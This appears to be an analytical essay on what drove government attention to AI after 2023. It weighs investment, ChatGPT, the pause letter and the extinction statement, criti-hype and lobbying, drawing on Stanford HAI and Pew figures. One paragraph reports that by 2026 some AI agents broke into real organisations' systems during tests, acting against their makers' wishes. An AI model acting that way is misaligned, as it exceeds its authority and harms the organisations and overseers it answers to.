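### Did attention follow the money?

Companies and investors put less money into AI in 2023 than in any of the three previous years. Private investment alone, which excludes mergers and share offerings, fell from $145 billion in 2021 to $113 billion in 2022 and $104 billion in 2023. (An earlier edition of the AI Index put the 2023 figure at $96 billion.) Meanwhile, governments became much more interested in AI. Stanford HAI counted 181 AI bills proposed in the US Congress in 2023, up from 88 the year before.

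Government attention to AI rose in 2024. Mentions in legislatures increased by 21%, the number of new laws rose from 30 to 40, and American federal agencies issued 59 regulations on AI, up from 25. A slow response to investment does not explain this rise. Investment peaked in 2021 and fell in 2022, so if governments were reacting two years late, their attention should have dropped in 2024.

AI investment and government attention match no better when compared within the same year. Investment more than doubled in 2025, but fewer witnesses spoke about AI in Congress than in 2023, and the number of federal AI regulations was 58, almost the same as the year before.

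Investment in generative AI, by contrast, rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford HAI. This figure is probably better evidence than total investment for the view that attention follows money. But it was small compared with what investors had put into AI companies in 2021, and most of it went to the United States. In 2023, the year the British government called a summit, private AI investment of all kinds rose by 22.1% in the United States but fell by 14.1% in the European Union and Britain combined.

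The link between investment and government attention also looks weaker when countries are compared. The table's investment totals and counts of laws come from the same edition of Stanford HAI's report.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2013–25, $ billion | AI laws, 2016–25 | Summits hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 757 | 25 | None |
| China | 132 | 1 | None |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 6 | Bletchley Park, and Seoul jointly |
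| Canada | 20 | 1 | None |
| France | 16 | 10 | Paris |
| India | 15 | 1 | New Delhi |
| South Korea | 11 | 17 | Seoul |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | None |

The two countries with the most AI investment have not hosted a summit in the series. The four that have hosted one together attracted about $76 billion, a tenth of the American total. Perhaps a government whose companies already lead in AI has less need of a summit to gain influence over the field.

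The number of laws is a crude measure, though. China regulates AI mainly through ministry rules, which do not count as laws, and its investment total leaves out state funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In India, the most unusual case, enthusiasm contributed more to hosting a summit than to passing laws. ThePrint (2026) reports that Indian students use generative AI more than American students do, and that Microsoft and Amazon had committed $52.5 billion to the country within a year, but that India passed only one AI law in a decade. It then hosted the largest summit of the series.

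Mentions of AI in parliament do not track investment either. Spanish lawmakers brought up AI in 1,200 sessions between 2016 and 2024, compared with 710 in Britain, although Spain is not among the 15 countries with the most private investment in AI.

### ChatGPT or the warnings?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers were already talking about AI far more often than in 2016. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that their mentions of AI in 81 countries rose nearly 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022, or about 37% a year on average. In 2023 mentions rose by 74%. On the earlier trend, lawmakers would have mentioned AI about 1,700 times that year instead of 2,175, so roughly half of the increase might have happened without ChatGPT or the warnings that followed it. This estimate combines two editions with slightly different methods, and it uses an average growth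 rate although actual growth varied from year to year, but it suggests that an existing trend sped up in 2023.

American public spending on AI grew fastest before ChatGPT could have affected it. It nearly doubled in 2021, then rose by 64% in 2022 and 22% in 2023. The number of new AI laws fell in 2023, but this is weak evidence of how interested lawmakers were, because most laws take longer than a year to pass. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024.

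Government attention to AI jumped in 2023 in forms that are quick and take little effort, such as debates, hearings and bills that might never become law. The number of witnesses on AI in Congress rose sevenfold. A summit with a non-binding declaration is also quick and fairly easy to arrange, which may be one reason the surge of interest took that form.

Yearly figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, from that of the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of May 2023, but the order of events helps. Between the letter and the statement, Britain's £100 million was still mainly for adopting large models, and the G7's leaders were interested in copyright and disinformation. These look like responses to ChatGPT's popularity. It was only after the statement that British officials turned the money towards testing for severe risks and Sunak announced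 a summit on safety.

The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT made governments pay more attention to AI, and the warnings changed what they focused on. However, the evidence that the warnings had this effect comes mainly from Britain, and politicians would probably have listened to them less closely if they had not just tried a chatbot themselves.

### Hope and fear from the same cause

Even if enthusiasm for AI and government attention to it had risen together every year, that would not show that one caused the other. When an AI system does something people thought impossible, investors expect larger profits and worried scientists expect larger dangers. If governments then act only because of the danger, their attention will still rise at the same time as investment.

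Enthusiasm for AI could correlate strongly with government attention without having any effect on it. Suppose perceived capability has a correlation of 0.9 with both enthusiasm and fear, fear has a correlation of 0.9 with government attention, and nothing else connects these four variables. Enthusiasm and attention would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which most researchers would call strong. The real series has at most ten yearly points, too few to correct for this problem with any confidence.

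In 2023, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 31 countries about products that use AI. About 54% said such products made them excited and 52% said they made them nervous, so some people must have felt both. The share who felt nervous had risen by 13 points in a year. According to Stanford HAI, optimism and nervousness about AI both rose worldwide in 2025.

Government attention to AI can also create enthusiasm for it. For example, €109 billion of private investment in France was announced at the Paris summit, and Stanford HAI lists the same sum among cases of governments investing in AI. The same announcement can therefore be counted as evidence of either enthusiasm or attention. After 2023, the large investment totals used to explain the summits were partly a result of them.

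### Is the fear part of the hype?

Some critics go further and deny that fear is a separate cause. Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but presents them as bad news. For example, someone who warns that online advertising can control people's minds believes what the advertising company tells its customers. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained that academic critics like to study the latest hyped technologies even though few people use them yet and older ones do more harm.

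Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that predictions of catastrophe assume AI is extraordinarily powerful or soon will be. On this view, that belief is false or greatly exaggerated, but the companies selling AI encourage it, and they profit when governments share it. A summit on catastrophic risk would therefore be another result of the boom.

The pause letter of March 2023 gives this some support. Its signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter, as published in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), quotes a statement in which OpenAI suggested that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems. The signatories replied that this point had come. They based part of their case on OpenAI's own view of where its work was heading,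 but they used it to ask the company to pause training, which few companies would want from their advertising.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered within days. The letter had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In their reply, published by DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the rest.

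Their main objections were that:

- language about powerful digital minds persuades people to trust systems such as ChatGPT too much;
- it places responsibility on the software when the companies that build it should be accountable;
- the letter ignored harm that was already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

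They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also thought the people most affected by AI should have a say, including migrants at borders monitored by machines and workers traumatised by filtering a chatbot's output.

The second objection is the strongest and does not depend on any forecast. If an AI system causes damage, the company that made it benefits when the public discusses what the machine "wanted" instead of the company's own responsibility. But a person can believe that AI may become very dangerous and still hold its makers responsible, as governments did in the Bletchley Declaration.

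The complaint about distraction is easier to test, and the record since 2023 does not support it well, because lawmakers kept acting on ordinary harms. Five American states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and at least twelve more passed them that year, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a complaint. Governments have written far more binding law about fake images than about human extinction. They might have done even more without the alarm about extinction, but there is no obvious sign of it.

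### How the claims about capability had fared by 2026

Whether the warnings were criti-hype depends largely on whether the companies' claims were inflated. The "grey goo" warning, for example, rested on an inflated claim, because nanotechnology never came close to self-copying machines. In 2023 a reasonable person could have expected AI to fall short of the claims made for it too, because GPT-4 made elementary mistakes and the minds described in the pause letter did not exist.

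By 2026 it was much harder to dismiss the danger of software acting against its makers' wishes outside the laboratory, which some critics had called imaginary in 2023. The UN's scientific panel had reported that AI agents were managing ever longer tasks. Some agents had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents show that products from the leading companies could act against their makers' wishes, though they do not prove that machines have minds or will kill anyone.

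Predictions about AI's effects on work had a more mixed record. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI made customer support staff 14–15% more productive and software developers 26% more productive. Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, but overall employment figures did not yet show large job losses. Documented AI incidents of all kinds rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), though journalists and researchers were also looking harder for them.

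The claim that AI would soon become much more capable has held up better than the critics expected. Companies can be right about their future products even if they exaggerate what their current ones can do. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe remains untested.

### Warnings without a product to sell

Fear of AI also predates the AI market. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His lecture, Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the mention of AI in the American nanotechnology law of 2003 all came before OpenAI was founded in 2015, so none of them could have been based on its marketing.

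Not all the warnings in 2023 came from people with a financial stake in AI. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed the extinction statement. They included company heads, who plainly had a stake, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about the dangers. Gebru and her co-authors thought academics in the field were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and many do depend on company money or hope for company jobs. But Hinton had a financial incentive to stay quiet and keep his post.

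Others had more mixed motives. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the pause letter, and Elon Musk signed it the same month he registered his own AI company. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argued that pausing systems stronger than GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and that many signatories worked for such rivals.

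These accusations are hard to reconcile, because free advertising for OpenAI would be unlikely to help its competitors overtake it. Some signatories may have wanted to slow a rival, some may have been frightened, and a few probably had both motives. Their motives matter less now because the pause did not happen and other evidence about the systems is available.

A smaller version of the criti-hype argument is still plausible, which is that the boom drew attention to a fear of AI that already existed. The warnings of 1951 and 2000 did not bring any prime ministers together. In 2023, similar warnings came from executives whose companies were suddenly famous, at a time when millions of people were using an AI product.

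### Did companies use fear to shape the rules?

Critics accuse large AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they warn of danger to get rules that suit them. The best evidence for this is Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful models. Rules of this kind are hardest on small competitors. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had quietly lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act.

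Stanford HAI calculated that company representatives also rose from 13% of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025. The share of academics fell from 26% to 15%, and that of government witnesses from 35% to 10%. The share of a mixed group that includes charities and campaigners rose to 38%, slightly more than the companies' share.

Supporters of the companies can respond by pointing to laws that the industry opposed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of frontier models before release and let the state's attorney general sue over harm. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its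 standards were excessive.

This is weaker evidence against the charge than it may seem. A law that exempts small companies gives large ones no advantage, so even a company seeking protection from competitors would probably oppose it. The California case does show that the companies could not control the fear they had helped to spread. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and its backers made the kind of argument found in the statement Altman had signed the year before.

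In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. The companies' behavior over these years is consistent with wanting a say in the rules and preferring disclosure to testing or lawsuits. That influence is worth worrying about, but it doesn't imply that the companies invented the danger. Chemical companies also lobby over safety rules for chemicals that are in fact poisonous.

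### Whose enthusiasm?

Enthusiasm for AI differs among investors, users, voters and people in government. American voters do not share the enthusiasm of American investors, who are by far the most enthusiastic in the world. In December 2022, 38% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the share was 52%, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. This was the fastest rise in concern since Pew had begun asking the question, and it happened in the same months that AI became popular.

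People can use AI heavily without being strongly attached to it. Researchers asked Americans who use generative AI how much money they would want to give it up for a month. By March 2026 the average was $125 but the median was only $11.40, so a small number of keen users account for most of the value, Stanford HAI reports. The number of users is also uncertain. One comparison of countries ranks the United States 24th, with 28.3% of its population using generative AI, while in a separate survey 56% of American adults said they used it.

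Governments expect a great deal from AI. The number of public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia grew from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, as officials tried to rely less on foreign suppliers. This spending comes partly from enthusiasm for what AI might do for an economy and partly from fear of depending on another country. That fear can lead a government to buy computers even if its voters are indifferent to them.

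In countries such as the United States, the public was mostly worried about AI, so the enthusiasm explanation works only if it refers to the expectations of investors, company heads and officials. In India, where more students use AI and the government wants it to spread, the public and officials may well share the same hopes.

Voters' wariness of AI gives leaders a reason to talk about safety, but it does not seem to determine whether they do. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked it and told federal agencies to remove barriers to American dominance in the field. Public opinion was much the same in both years, and Pew found about half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2025.
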